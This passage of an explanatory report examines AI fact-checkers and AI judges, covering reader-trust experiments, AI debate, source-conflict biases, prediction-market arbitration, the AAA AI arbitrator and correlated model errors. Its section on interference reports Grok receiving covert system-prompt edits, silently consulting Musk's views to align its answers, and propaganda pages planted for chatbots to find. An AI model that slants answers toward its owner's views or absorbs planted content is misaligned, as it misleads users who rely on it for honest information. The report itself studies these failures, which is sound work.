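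Based on the first experiment's figures, a checker must judge about 51 percent of true headlines correctly to raise average trust in them. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini fall below that threshold, having rejected about 69 percent of true PolitiFact claims when answering from memory. If readers responded as they did in the experiment, such a checker would lower their trust in true claims by about 0.37 points on average, even while catching most false ones.

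### How far the results carry

Most of these participants were Americans whom researchers paid to read verdicts they might otherwise have ignored. The study by He, Horne and Nevo required participants to have at least one exchange with the chatbot about every headline. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that people who trusted AI were easier to sway in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to sway. Regular Grok users may well both trust AI and use it often, so the surveys could overstate or understate Grok's influence on them.

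Most of the experiments also measured belief within minutes. Costello, Rabb and colleagues surveyed some participants again after a second apparent attempt on Trump's life, two months after the first. Those who had talked to the debunking AI had about half the odds of believing that the truth would stay hidden from most people. But a month after the Kirk experiment, the conversations had no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. General belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower, which was only just significant. These follow-ups tested whether scepticism spread to new events, but were far too short to show whether people come to depend on AI checkers.

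Participants may also guess what researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which is called a demand effect. The design by He, Horne and Nevo is particularly open to this because people rated a headline, saw a verdict and then rated the same headline again. No comparison group rated headlines twice without seeing a verdict.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues argue that demand effects don't explain their results. Conversations that promoted a theory raised belief in it but had little effect on what people said they would post, whereas after debunking conversations the share willing to post in support of a theory fell by 24 percentage points. Someone trying to please the researchers should have changed both answers. This is only a partial defence, because moving a belief slider is easier than saying you would publicly endorse a conspiracy theory.

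Demand effects, where participants answer as they think the researchers want, would probably exaggerate responses to both right and wrong verdicts, so the similarity between the responses is more trustworthy than their size. A stronger experiment would randomly show readers either a correct or a wrong verdict on the same headline, without first asking them to rate it. Researchers could ask about the headline a week later in a survey that seemed unrelated, then correct anyone they had misled.

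## Experiments and trials with AI as judge of a dispute

People who read an AI's verdict on a headline can ignore it, but someone who loses a dispute usually has to pay. Suppose a builder claims $20,000 for extra work, the owner says nobody approved it, and neither has a document to prove it. A fact-checker could answer "not enough information", but a judge has to decide, and relies on a burden of proof, a rule about who loses when the evidence is too weak. In most civil disputes the burden falls on the person making the claim, so the builder gets nothing. A judge should also stick to the record, the evidence that both sides have seen and had a chance to answer, whereas a fact-checker can search anywhere. A judge's reasons also matter more than a fact-checker's, because the loser will probably object.

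### One adviser or two

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question while a person decides. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged 121 COVID-19 claims that experts had checked against journal articles.

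Each participant judged whether a claim was true or false, talked with the AI for three rounds and then answered again. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, citing sources. In the comparison sessions, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random, so it was wrong about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after the conversations.

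| Participants | Two advisers | One adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Among sceptics, debate's final lead of 4.7 points was not statistically significant. The published figures also imply that debate was no better at correcting mistakes. Sceptics who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one in about 46 percent of debates and 49 percent of sessions with one adviser. Debate did better because it misled fewer people who were already right. Across all participants, about 15 percent of correct first answers became wrong after a debate, compared with 31 percent after a session with one adviser.

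An adviser that is wrong half the time is also a weak rival. Participants ended up right in 84 percent of sessions when the single adviser argued for the correct answer, and in 37 percent when it argued for the wrong one. With an adviser that is right with probability *q*, their accuracy would be about

> 84*q* + 37(1 − *q*) percent

This reaches the debate's 70.1 percent when *q* is about 0.7. If people responded the same way, a single adviser that was right more than about 70 percent of the time would have helped them more than the debate did. Debate is more useful when nobody knows how much to trust the adviser, which is the situation Irving and colleagues had in mind.

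A larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern among 507 people, about half of whom held a mistaken general belief about the little-known scientific or technical topic they had to judge. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single adviser left it about the same (51.3 percent before, 48.8 after). But 57.6 percent is not much better than chance, and guessing alone would tend to raise a group that starts below 50 percent towards that level.

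Debate helped AI judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that just missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

In earlier results summarised by Carro and colleagues, debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Without that advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. An arbitrator facing thousands of pages of contracts is closer to the first case, and one with a two-page record is closer to the second.

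### When the documents disagree

Most AI judges read conflicting documents instead of hearing a debate. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or event. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. But showing the same social media user's table twice made all 13 prefer it to the government agency's. When the models could say that the question had no answer, nine gave that option an average probability below 13 percent.

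This is a serious weakness in a dispute, because a party can easily repeat one assertion across ten exhibits. The problem may remain even if each exhibit words the assertion differently. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which paraphrased documents making a single argument outweighed distinct pieces of evidence.

Newer models often recognise which source is more reliable but differ in whether they act on this. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave models two conflicting reports and told them how often each source had been right before. They then swapped the track records and measured how much the models' choices changed. In other tests, they varied the order of the reports and whether the reports came from independent observations. The table gives each effect in percentage points.

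| Model | Swapping track records | Independence of reports | Order of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.0 | 55.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.3 | 70.2 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 8.2 |

All five models identified the source with the better record at least 98 percent of the time. These disputes had no correct answer, so a large effect isn't necessarily better than a small one. But a party could win or lose on the same record depending on which model judged the dispute. When a trusted document settled the matter, all five models were right at least 96 percent of the time.

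AI systems can also detect conflicting evidence but omit the conflict from what they write. In *ConflictScore* (2026), Liu, Halfaker and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare single claims with each document in turn, and it detected 90 percent of the conflicts. They then had three other models write reports from conflicting documents. Some documents supported and others contradicted between 50 and 56 percent of the claims in these reports. Telling the models to be balanced made little difference. These percentages may be too high, because the scoring can split a fair sentence such as "A reports X, but B reports Y" into two one-sided claims.

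Listing conflicts before answering seems to improve accuracy. Liu and colleagues showed models the conflicts behind their answers to a set of trick questions and let them answer again, and accuracy rose by one to four points. An AI judge could similarly list where the parties' documents disagree before it drafts a decision.

### Settling bets

On a prediction market, people bet on whether an event will happen, and someone then has to say whether it did. According to readon's *Strange Judges*, Kalshi settles disputes itself, while Polymarket sends them to an outside service called UMA. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) explain how UMA works. Someone proposes an outcome and puts up money as a guarantee. If nobody challenges the proposal within a set period, it stands. A challenge can lead to a vote among people who own UMA's digital tokens, and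 those with more tokens have more votes.

One such vote concerned the question "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?", on which people traded more than $200 million. The market covered 22 May to 30 June 2025, when Ukraine's president attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others said it lacked the usual elements, such as a matching jacket and trousers or a tie. Traders proposed and disputed both "Yes" and "No", and the token holders chose "No". Losing traders complained that a few large holders controlled the vote and had interpreted the question subjectively. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, rejected claims of manipulation.

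The traders disagreed about what counts as a suit. Everyone could see what the president was wearing, so better evidence would not have helped, and an AI judge would also have had to choose a definition. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a similar dispute over whether an interim agreement met a requirement for "permanent" peace. The Defiant (2026) reports another over whether the company Strategy had sold bitcoin by 31 May. Strategy had sold bitcoin by that date but did not disclose the sale until 1 June.

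The voters may also have money at stake. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, reports that a Wall Street Journal analysis found token holders often voted on markets where they had placed bets. An AI judge has no bets, but whoever chooses the model and its instructions might.

Wen and colleagues tested AI judges on 259 past disputes. They gave five models web search and told them to use only information from before UMA's decision. DeepSeek V3.1 chose the same outcome as UMA's voters 89.6 percent of the time, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 88.0 percent, and the search version of GPT-4o 71.4 percent. These figures measure agreement with the voters, so a model that correctly disagreed with a wrong decision would score lower. The models may also have found reports of the result, because the instruction didn't block later pages. Wen and colleagues suggest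 that AI could assist human voters and don't propose replacing them.

Polymarket already settles some simple markets automatically. A feed of market prices decides bets on whether bitcoin will rise or fall over five or 15 minutes, with no period for disputes, according to Chainlink's *The DeFi Moment for Prediction Markets*. Chainlink supplies the feed and is planning a hybrid system for more subjective questions. Polymarket's arrangements may soon change, because in October 2026 it was testing a rebuilt system with interchangeable settlement services (Smith, 2026, *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets*).

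### What arbitrators hand over

The American Arbitration Association restricts its AI arbitrator to two-party construction disputes. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* adds that the claims must be small and free of complex factual or legal issues, though the association planned to extend the service to larger claims and other industries in 2026.

When the parties check the AI's summaries, they should catch a misread invoice or a missing claim, but they don't get to check the reasoning that follows. The human arbitrator has to do that, and the American Arbitration Association holds the arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting any errors. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke therefore calls the system a "supervised workflow" rather than a robot judge.

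How much protection this gives depends on how closely the arbitrator reads the record. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people accepted 36 percent of wrong AI verdicts even though the evidence was on the same screen. An arbitrator should do better, because arbitrators are trained and have a professional duty to be careful. But the promised savings come partly from the arbitrator doing less work, and an arbitrator who starts from a finished draft may never consider a different answer.

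The AI learned from more than 1,500 of the association's past construction awards, and Hahn Loeser's *AAA-ICDR® Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution* raises the question of which cases these were and who won them. If subcontractors usually lost because they kept poor records, a model might learn to predict that they will lose even when their records are good. The association could test for this by swapping the parties' roles in invented cases while keeping the evidence the same.

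### What sways an AI judge

Older AI judges often changed their verdict when the two sides swapped places, but newer ones rarely do. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, asked models which of two answers to a question was better, then changed details that should not matter, such as the order of the answers. Swapping the order changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for two models from 2024, but at most six in 100 for each of five models from 2026. These figures exclude changes that happen when a model gets the same request twice.

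Length and tone still affect AI judges' decisions. The 2026 models tended to mark down good answers that had been padded. Adding padding or an emotional tone to one of the answers lowered their average accuracy on maths and science questions from between 94 and 98 percent to between 77 and 84 percent. Some of the emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole effect. The models also tended to decide against a better answer if it contained an invented citation, which may be reasonable.

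Layout can also affect an AI judge's decision. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their style bias, mostly a preference for formatted text over plain prose, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, while their position bias was at most 0.04.

None of these tests used real legal disputes, but in a real one, people without lawyers would probably be at a disadvantage. A homeowner without a lawyer is more likely than a building company to submit a long, angry, unformatted letter. A system could reduce this disadvantage by putting both sides' arguments into the same plain format and asking each side to approve the result, much as the AI arbitrator does with its summaries.

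On a harder set of questions, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B also changed about nine percent of their verdicts when given the same request again. "Typed decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text, are more consistent and about 37 times cheaper. However, they give the loser no reasons, and all eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested were sensitive to order, changing up to 24 verdicts in 100.

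### When an AI judge is defensible

AI judging is easiest to defend when the parties agree on the rules before they know who will benefit. For the suit market, it might have been enough to define "suit" or name a newspaper whose description would count. But nobody can foresee every ambiguity. Wen and colleagues asked models to predict from a market's rules whether it would end in a dispute, and the best model was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The rules therefore also need a default for unclear cases, such as a burden of proof or a refund.

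Both sides should also see everything the AI uses. If it searches the web after the parties have made their arguments, it may rely on a page that one of them could have shown to be wrong. A fixed record lets anyone rerun the case with the documents in a different order or the duplicates removed. If the verdict changes, the case should go to a person. People who ask Grok during an argument on X have no agreed rules or fixed record, so its reply is better treated as advice than as a judgment.

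The loser also needs a way to appeal, and a second AI may be a poor choice to hear the appeal. Lukassen and colleagues found that the prompts that made typed decision models change their verdicts were largely the same ones that affected the 2026 language models, with a correlation of 0.95. A human reviewer with no stake in the outcome is less likely to repeat the AI's mistake if they read the evidence as well as the AI's draft. In the American Arbitration Association's system, the parties never see the draft, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator changed it.

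## Cases of interference by owners and outsiders

The company that runs a chatbot gives it standing instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation. Adding one sentence to this prompt can change the answers that millions of people get. Most documented cases involve Grok, partly because it answers in public, where anyone can notice something odd.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

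In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore all sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI let users read the prompt, and several posted about the instruction. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added it without asking anyone and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

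For a few hours on 14 May, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, as 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported. xAI said an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI reversed the change, admitted that someone had got around its review process and promised more checks. IT-Online reported that xAI also started publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change.

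The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI blamed an unauthorised change both times. If that is true, one person could still change Grok's answer to a political question for every user three months after xAI had learned of the problem. The May change was unusually clumsy because it affected answers to unrelated questions. If it had affected only questions about South Africa, many users would probably have taken the answers for Grok's ordinary view.

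Over the 4 July weekend, xAI itself added a line encouraging "politically incorrect" claims to Grok's published instructions, and Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that xAI began deleting posts on 8 July and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it.

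xAI later gave a different explanation, saying that a code update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions about how Grok should interpret users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI then removed the old code, rebuilt the system and published the new prompt.

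Both the new line and the old instructions may have contributed to the posts. On 15 July, xAI restored a prompt allowing "politically incorrect" answers, so it apparently didn't think the new line was enough to cause the posts by itself. Its explanation also shows a weakness in publishing prompts, since the published file may not contain everything the model reads if code can add other instructions.

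### Answers that follow the owner

That same month, users discovered that Grok 4, xAI's newest model, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Its visible reasoning showed that it searched Musk's posts on X before answering "Israel". MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that in another test, by the data scientist Jeremy Howard, 54 of the 64 citations concerned Musk's views.

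xAI probably didn't intend this. Grok's system prompt didn't mention Musk and asked for sources representing all sides. Willison suggests that the model had information that Musk owned xAI, and so searched for his views when asked for an opinion. Another user saw Grok search for its own past statements instead and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, it ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides.

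xAI confirmed on 15 July that the model had been searching for Musk's or the company's views so as to align itself with them. It added an instruction to reason independently of Musk, xAI and earlier versions of Grok. An owner's views can therefore affect answers without anyone ordering it, and in this case users could detect it only because Grok displayed its searches.

After Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

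The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the newspaper tested the effect of such changes by asking Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts xAI had used at different times. By 11 July 2025, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the passage quoted by FlowingData (2025).

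This is stronger evidence than a collection of screenshots because the reporters changed the instructions and kept the questions the same. A version of Grok for businesses, which lacked these instructions, gave more neutral answers. Researchers who test Grok only through such a version could miss a slant that users of X see.

A chatbot's political answer can change without becoming false. In June, Grok said that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier, which several studies support. With the July instructions, it said that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. The first answer is about deaths and the second is about incidents, so both could be true. An owner can change readers' impressions by changing which measure the chatbot uses, and a test of individual facts may not detect this.

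In October 2026, the company Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University published a test in which they asked two models, through the developer interface, to name one candidate to vote for in each of nearly 500 American election races. The results below come from Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026).

| Model | With web search, nearly 500 races | Without search, 30 races |
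|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | Republican in 92% | Declined 27 times, Democrat 3 times |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Democrat in 97% | Declined 5 times, Democrat 24 times, Republican once |

Grok's preference seems to come from how it searches. It linked to a conservative Christian voter guide in 39 percent of its answers and to the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 percent. The researchers found that a request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens, or pieces of text, which they could neither see nor remove. These could be hidden political instructions or just ordinary directions for using the search tool.

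Musk has spent heavily on Republican candidates, but the 92 percent alone doesn't show whether he interfered. GPT leaned even further the other way, and nobody has shown that OpenAI intended this. The test also forced a choice that the ordinary apps refused to make, although Parikh got similar recommendations from the apps with simple prompts.

Grok has often disagreed with its owner, too. In November 2025, PJ Media (2025), a conservative outlet, complained that Grok recommended Democrats when users showed it sample ballots from Virginia and California. Vetto, a company that tests AI models, rated Grok 4.3 the most neutral of five models in long conversations where a simulated user pressed for a political position. Grok passed 72 percent of the time, and second-placed Claude Opus 4.8 passed 57 percent. This evidence suggests that Musk does not control every answer, though it does not rule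 out interference on particular questions.

The cases also don't show how common interference is. People noticed them because the posts were bizarre, the prompt was public or Grok displayed its searches. Companies whose chatbots answer in private get less of this scrutiny, so having fewer known cases doesn't mean they interfere less.

### Grokipedia

Musk's company also uses Grok to write Grokipedia, an encyclopedia he launched in late 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. Grok copied hundreds of thousands of Wikipedia's articles, as the licence permits, then added and changed material. Bill Adair, the journalist who founded PolitiFact, checked the two articles about "Bill Adair" and describes the result in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026).

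One Grokipedia article merged the life of the journalist Adair with that of a baseball player of the same name, who died in 2002. The other was about the journalist but contained 32 errors, although it was labeled as fact-checked by Grok. Adair classed only seven of the 32 as details Grok had invented. Wikipedia's article on Adair had no errors and was 700 words long, compared with 5,600 for Grokipedia's.

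But Adair also found that Grok was good at digging up details from obscure parts of the internet, and that its articles sometimes offered context and balance that Wikipedia's lacked. Wikipedia's entry on Adair dwelt on trivial events and contained no criticism of Adair's work.

Adair is well placed to spot mistakes in his own biography, but two articles are too few to establish an error rate for the whole encyclopedia. The errors also aren't evidence of interference, since nobody gains from falsely saying that a journalist had a baseball career. The studies he cites on Grokipedia's low-credibility sources and occasional slant to the right are more relevant to the question of interference.

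The clearest risk is having one company in charge. Grokipedia shows readers' edit requests and whether they were accepted, but Wikipedia publishes every change and who made it. Grokipedia stopped updating without explanation in spring 2026 and resumed only in late September. During that time its readers could not get articles corrected, whereas Wikipedia's volunteers can correct an article at any time.

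### Stories planted for chatbots to find

Outsiders can influence a chatbot by publishing pages for it to read, even though they can't rewrite its instructions. Some propaganda networks publish the same false story on many websites, and it may end up in a model's training data or search results. This works best when reliable coverage is scarce. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition can make even a weak source more persuasive.

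NPR's test of false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran and their allies gives some idea of how vulnerable chatbots are to such stories, but it doesn't show that planted pages caused the wrong answers. A chatbot may also give a wrong answer because it finds nothing useful or accepts the false premise of a question. To establish the cause, auditors would have to trace wrong answers to planted pages, or compare answers with and without those pages in the search results.

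In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit of chatbots, the share of answers containing a falsehood ranged from 10 percent for Claude to about 57 percent for Inflection's chatbot, though not every falsehood in that audit was planted.

Community Notes can also support such stories. Alice, a company that sells tools for detecting manipulation, examined 2,018 social media posts promoting content from Pravda, a network of propaganda sites linked to a Russian state operation. Of these posts, 156 had Community Notes, and 12 percent of those notes, or about 19, supported Pravda's content. Some of the people who wrote these supportive notes may have been ordinary users who believed the story.

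### Coordinated rating

People can also work together to get a note shown or hidden. In *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes*, Indicator identified five accounts that tried to protect 84 posts by Britain's Conservative Party during the 2024 election. The accounts wrote notes saying that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words, and voted against 97 percent of the corrective notes. Visible notes disappeared from these posts at a higher rate than usual.

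Nobody knows who ran the accounts, and X did not respond to Indicator's questions. The accounts' objections were sometimes right, and other users often opposed the same notes, since any note on a party leader's post will have people who oppose it in good faith. The notes disappeared at an unusual rate, which suggests that the group had an effect but doesn't prove that it caused every disappearance.

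Indicator compares the case with a simulation in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, in which 5 to 20 percent of raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted. About 1.3 million people have rated notes on X, so even 5 percent would be 65,000 people. Five accounts matter only because each note gets few ratings. The human notes in Li and Bakker's study had a median of 51 ratings, so five raters would be about a tenth of those rating a typical note.

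The simulation also showed that X's filter against raters who keep disagreeing with the final outcome can fail. Once about 12 percent of raters consistently voted down good notes, their votes shifted the outcome itself, so the filter no longer detected them.

Coordinated groups may also get weak notes shown. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, tested this on copies of real ratings, not the live system. They estimated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift up to 10.7 percent of notes with below-median scores over the threshold for being shown, but none of those scoring below −0.05. The team includes X's Community Notes staff. The estimate covers only the core formula, not the safeguards around it.

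Those safeguards check for people who rate together suspiciously often, and recalculate scores without the most active 0.1 percent of raters. X also added a check that compares a note's overall score with its score among people X asked to rate it. If the two differ too much, the note stays hidden. A group can't choose whom X asks, so it would need far more accounts to pass the check. The check can only hide notes, so it would not help an accurate note that a group had voted down.

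A few people can have a large influence without coordinating. When Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, reran X's algorithm without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of 152,565 shown notes lost that status. The most active raters were also more partisan than the rest. But these ten people's ratings had helped to get the lost notes shown, so the result measures how much the programme depends on these raters and isn't evidence of abuse.

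Ratings alone rarely show why people voted as they did. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that opposition from raters with differing viewpoints contributed to the disappearance of notes that had been shown. It suggests that these raters may have been weeding out poor notes, voting for ideological reasons, or both. The Federalist (2024), a conservative outlet, accused Kamala Harris's presidential campaign of trying to block notes, but its evidence for that aim came from one user of the campaign's Discord server. Indicator had better evidence in the British case because the accounts copied one another's text and two of them were active almost only during the election. A more careful group would be much harder to distinguish from volunteers who simply disagree with a note.

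## Arguments about concentrated epistemic authority

An owner who alters a chatbot's answers does more damage if readers have stopped judging claims for themselves. But nobody can check everything, so everyone has to rely partly on others. Philosophers disagree about when this reliance is reasonable, and their debate helps distinguish sensible trust in AI fact-checkers from trust that could concentrate power.

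### Taking someone else's word

A source has epistemic authority when others accept its word in place of their own judgement. The best-known defence of such deference adapts the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) explains that treating someone as an authority means letting that person's belief replace one's other reasons on the question, instead of just adding to them, which is called pre-emption. On this account, pre-emption is justified when a person conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working the question out alone.

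Suppose a reader judges 70 of 100 true-or-false claims correctly and a checker judges 90 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 34 claims, and the checker will be right on 27 of those and the reader on seven. Unless the reader can tell which seven those are, overruling the checker will usually be a mistake.

Critics reply that people can sometimes tell when an authority is wrong. Someone who stood in the crowd at the Boston protest knew that the video was new, even if the AI note's author was usually right. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) calls replacing all of one's own reasons with an authority's a "Hobbesian approach" and argues that it has problematic results. *To preempt or not to preempt* concludes that people should neither always replace their reasons with an authority's nor always add the two together.

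Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks pre-emption is riskier with AI, because its errors come without the hesitation or broken professional norms that can give a human expert away. Lange would treat an AI's verdict as one reason among others, and would withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- The claim lies outside the field in which the AI has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
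- A comparably reliable source disagrees.
- The user knows something that the AI probably did not consider.

In all other cases the user defers, so in practice this differs from Zagzebski's view less than it first appears to.

Philosophers also disagree about whether an AI can be an authority at all. Lange thinks some AI systems meet Christoph Jäger's definition in particular fields. On that definition, an authority must actually be in a much better position to know, and must be able and prepared to help. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* points out that testimony is usually defined as requiring an intention to communicate, which present AIs probably lack. The argument about concentration does not depend on settling this disagreement, because people believe Grok's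 answers either way.

Assessing these arguments requires distinguishing deserved trust, influence and power to decide. A checker deserves trust if it is more accurate than the person relying on it, on the kind of claim in question. It has influence if people change their beliefs because of its verdicts. It has power to decide if its verdicts take effect regardless of what anyone believes. A careful local reporter may deserve trust but have almost no influence. Grok has a lot of influence on X, but its replies cannot hide a post. The models that discard drafts inside the Community Writer have power to decide because raters never see those drafts, though few readers know that these models exist.

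### The argument

The worry about concentration is mainly that AI checkers will gain more influence than they deserve. It can be put as four premises and a conclusion:

1. People defer to checkers that are usually right.
2. A few models do most of the checking.
3. Those models make the same mistakes.
4. Deference weakens the people and institutions that would catch the mistakes.
5. So mistakes, or an owner's preferences, can persist without anyone noticing.

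The argument needs all four premises. If people ignored AI verdicts, the errors would do little harm. If many different models did the checking, or a few models erred on different claims, users would keep seeing conflicting answers. If reporters and volunteers kept working as before, they could catch mistakes that every model made.

Readers in experiments often followed wrong verdicts and wrong warning labels, which is good evidence that people defer. The best objection is that this deference is partial. Participants in the experiment by Warren and colleagues accepted only a minority of the wrong verdicts, and some people who tag Grok want to win an argument rather than learn anything.

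Deferring to a checker that is usually right can be sensible, but problems arise when people extend that trust to other kinds of claims. Someone who has seen Grok answer fifty settled questions correctly has little reason to trust it about a video posted ten minutes ago, but its answer about the video looks like the others.

The premise that a few models do most of the checking holds on X. The Community Writer, which relies on Grok, produces about half of the notes shown there. A reader who compares Grok's reply with the note under a post may therefore be comparing two outputs from Grok, although human raters have approved the note.

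The premise that authority is concentrated is weaker where people can choose among many models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, all available through one service. Anyone who distrusts one company's chatbot can switch to another in seconds. How much this protects them depends on whether the other chatbot makes different mistakes.

### What independence is worth

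Suppose five checkers are each right about 80 percent of true-or-false claims, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right when at least three of them are:

> 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.94

If five checkers are each right 80 percent of the time and make their errors independently, their majority vote is right about 94 percent of the time. Five copies of one checker always give the same answer, so their vote is right only 80 percent of the time.

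Real models fall in between. If all five checkers give the same answer on a share *c* of claims and judge the rest independently, the majority is right with probability 0.8*c* + 0.94(1 − *c*). In this simple case, *c* is also the correlation between any two checkers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fall on the same claims. With a correlation of 0.56, the majority is right about 86 percent of the time, so more than half the benefit of using five checkers is lost.

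Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured exactly that correlation among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The three models had to choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. To express the overlap, the researchers calculated how many independent judges would carry the same amount of statistical information:

> effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

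The models were right 92 percent of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93.3 percent of the time. A majority vote of three independent judges, each 92 percent accurate, would have been right about 98 percent of the time.

Using different companies' models barely helped. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. Adding five smaller open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent models, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger group's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, less often than GPT, Claude and Grok alone, so the added independence did not make up for the smaller models' lower accuracy.

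*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a much larger collection of models. Among 71 models answering multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. Among 349 other models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers controlled for which company made them. As checkers improve, they will make fewer mistakes, but comparing their answers may catch a smaller share of the mistakes that remain.

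Taking a vote among models can even be less accurate than using the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but nobody could have told which one from the votes.

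Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the worst case, in which every model is wrong. All 67 of Chen's models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, while the correlations between pairs predicted that all would fail only 2.3 percent. No vote or choice among those models could have produced a right answer to any of the 17.

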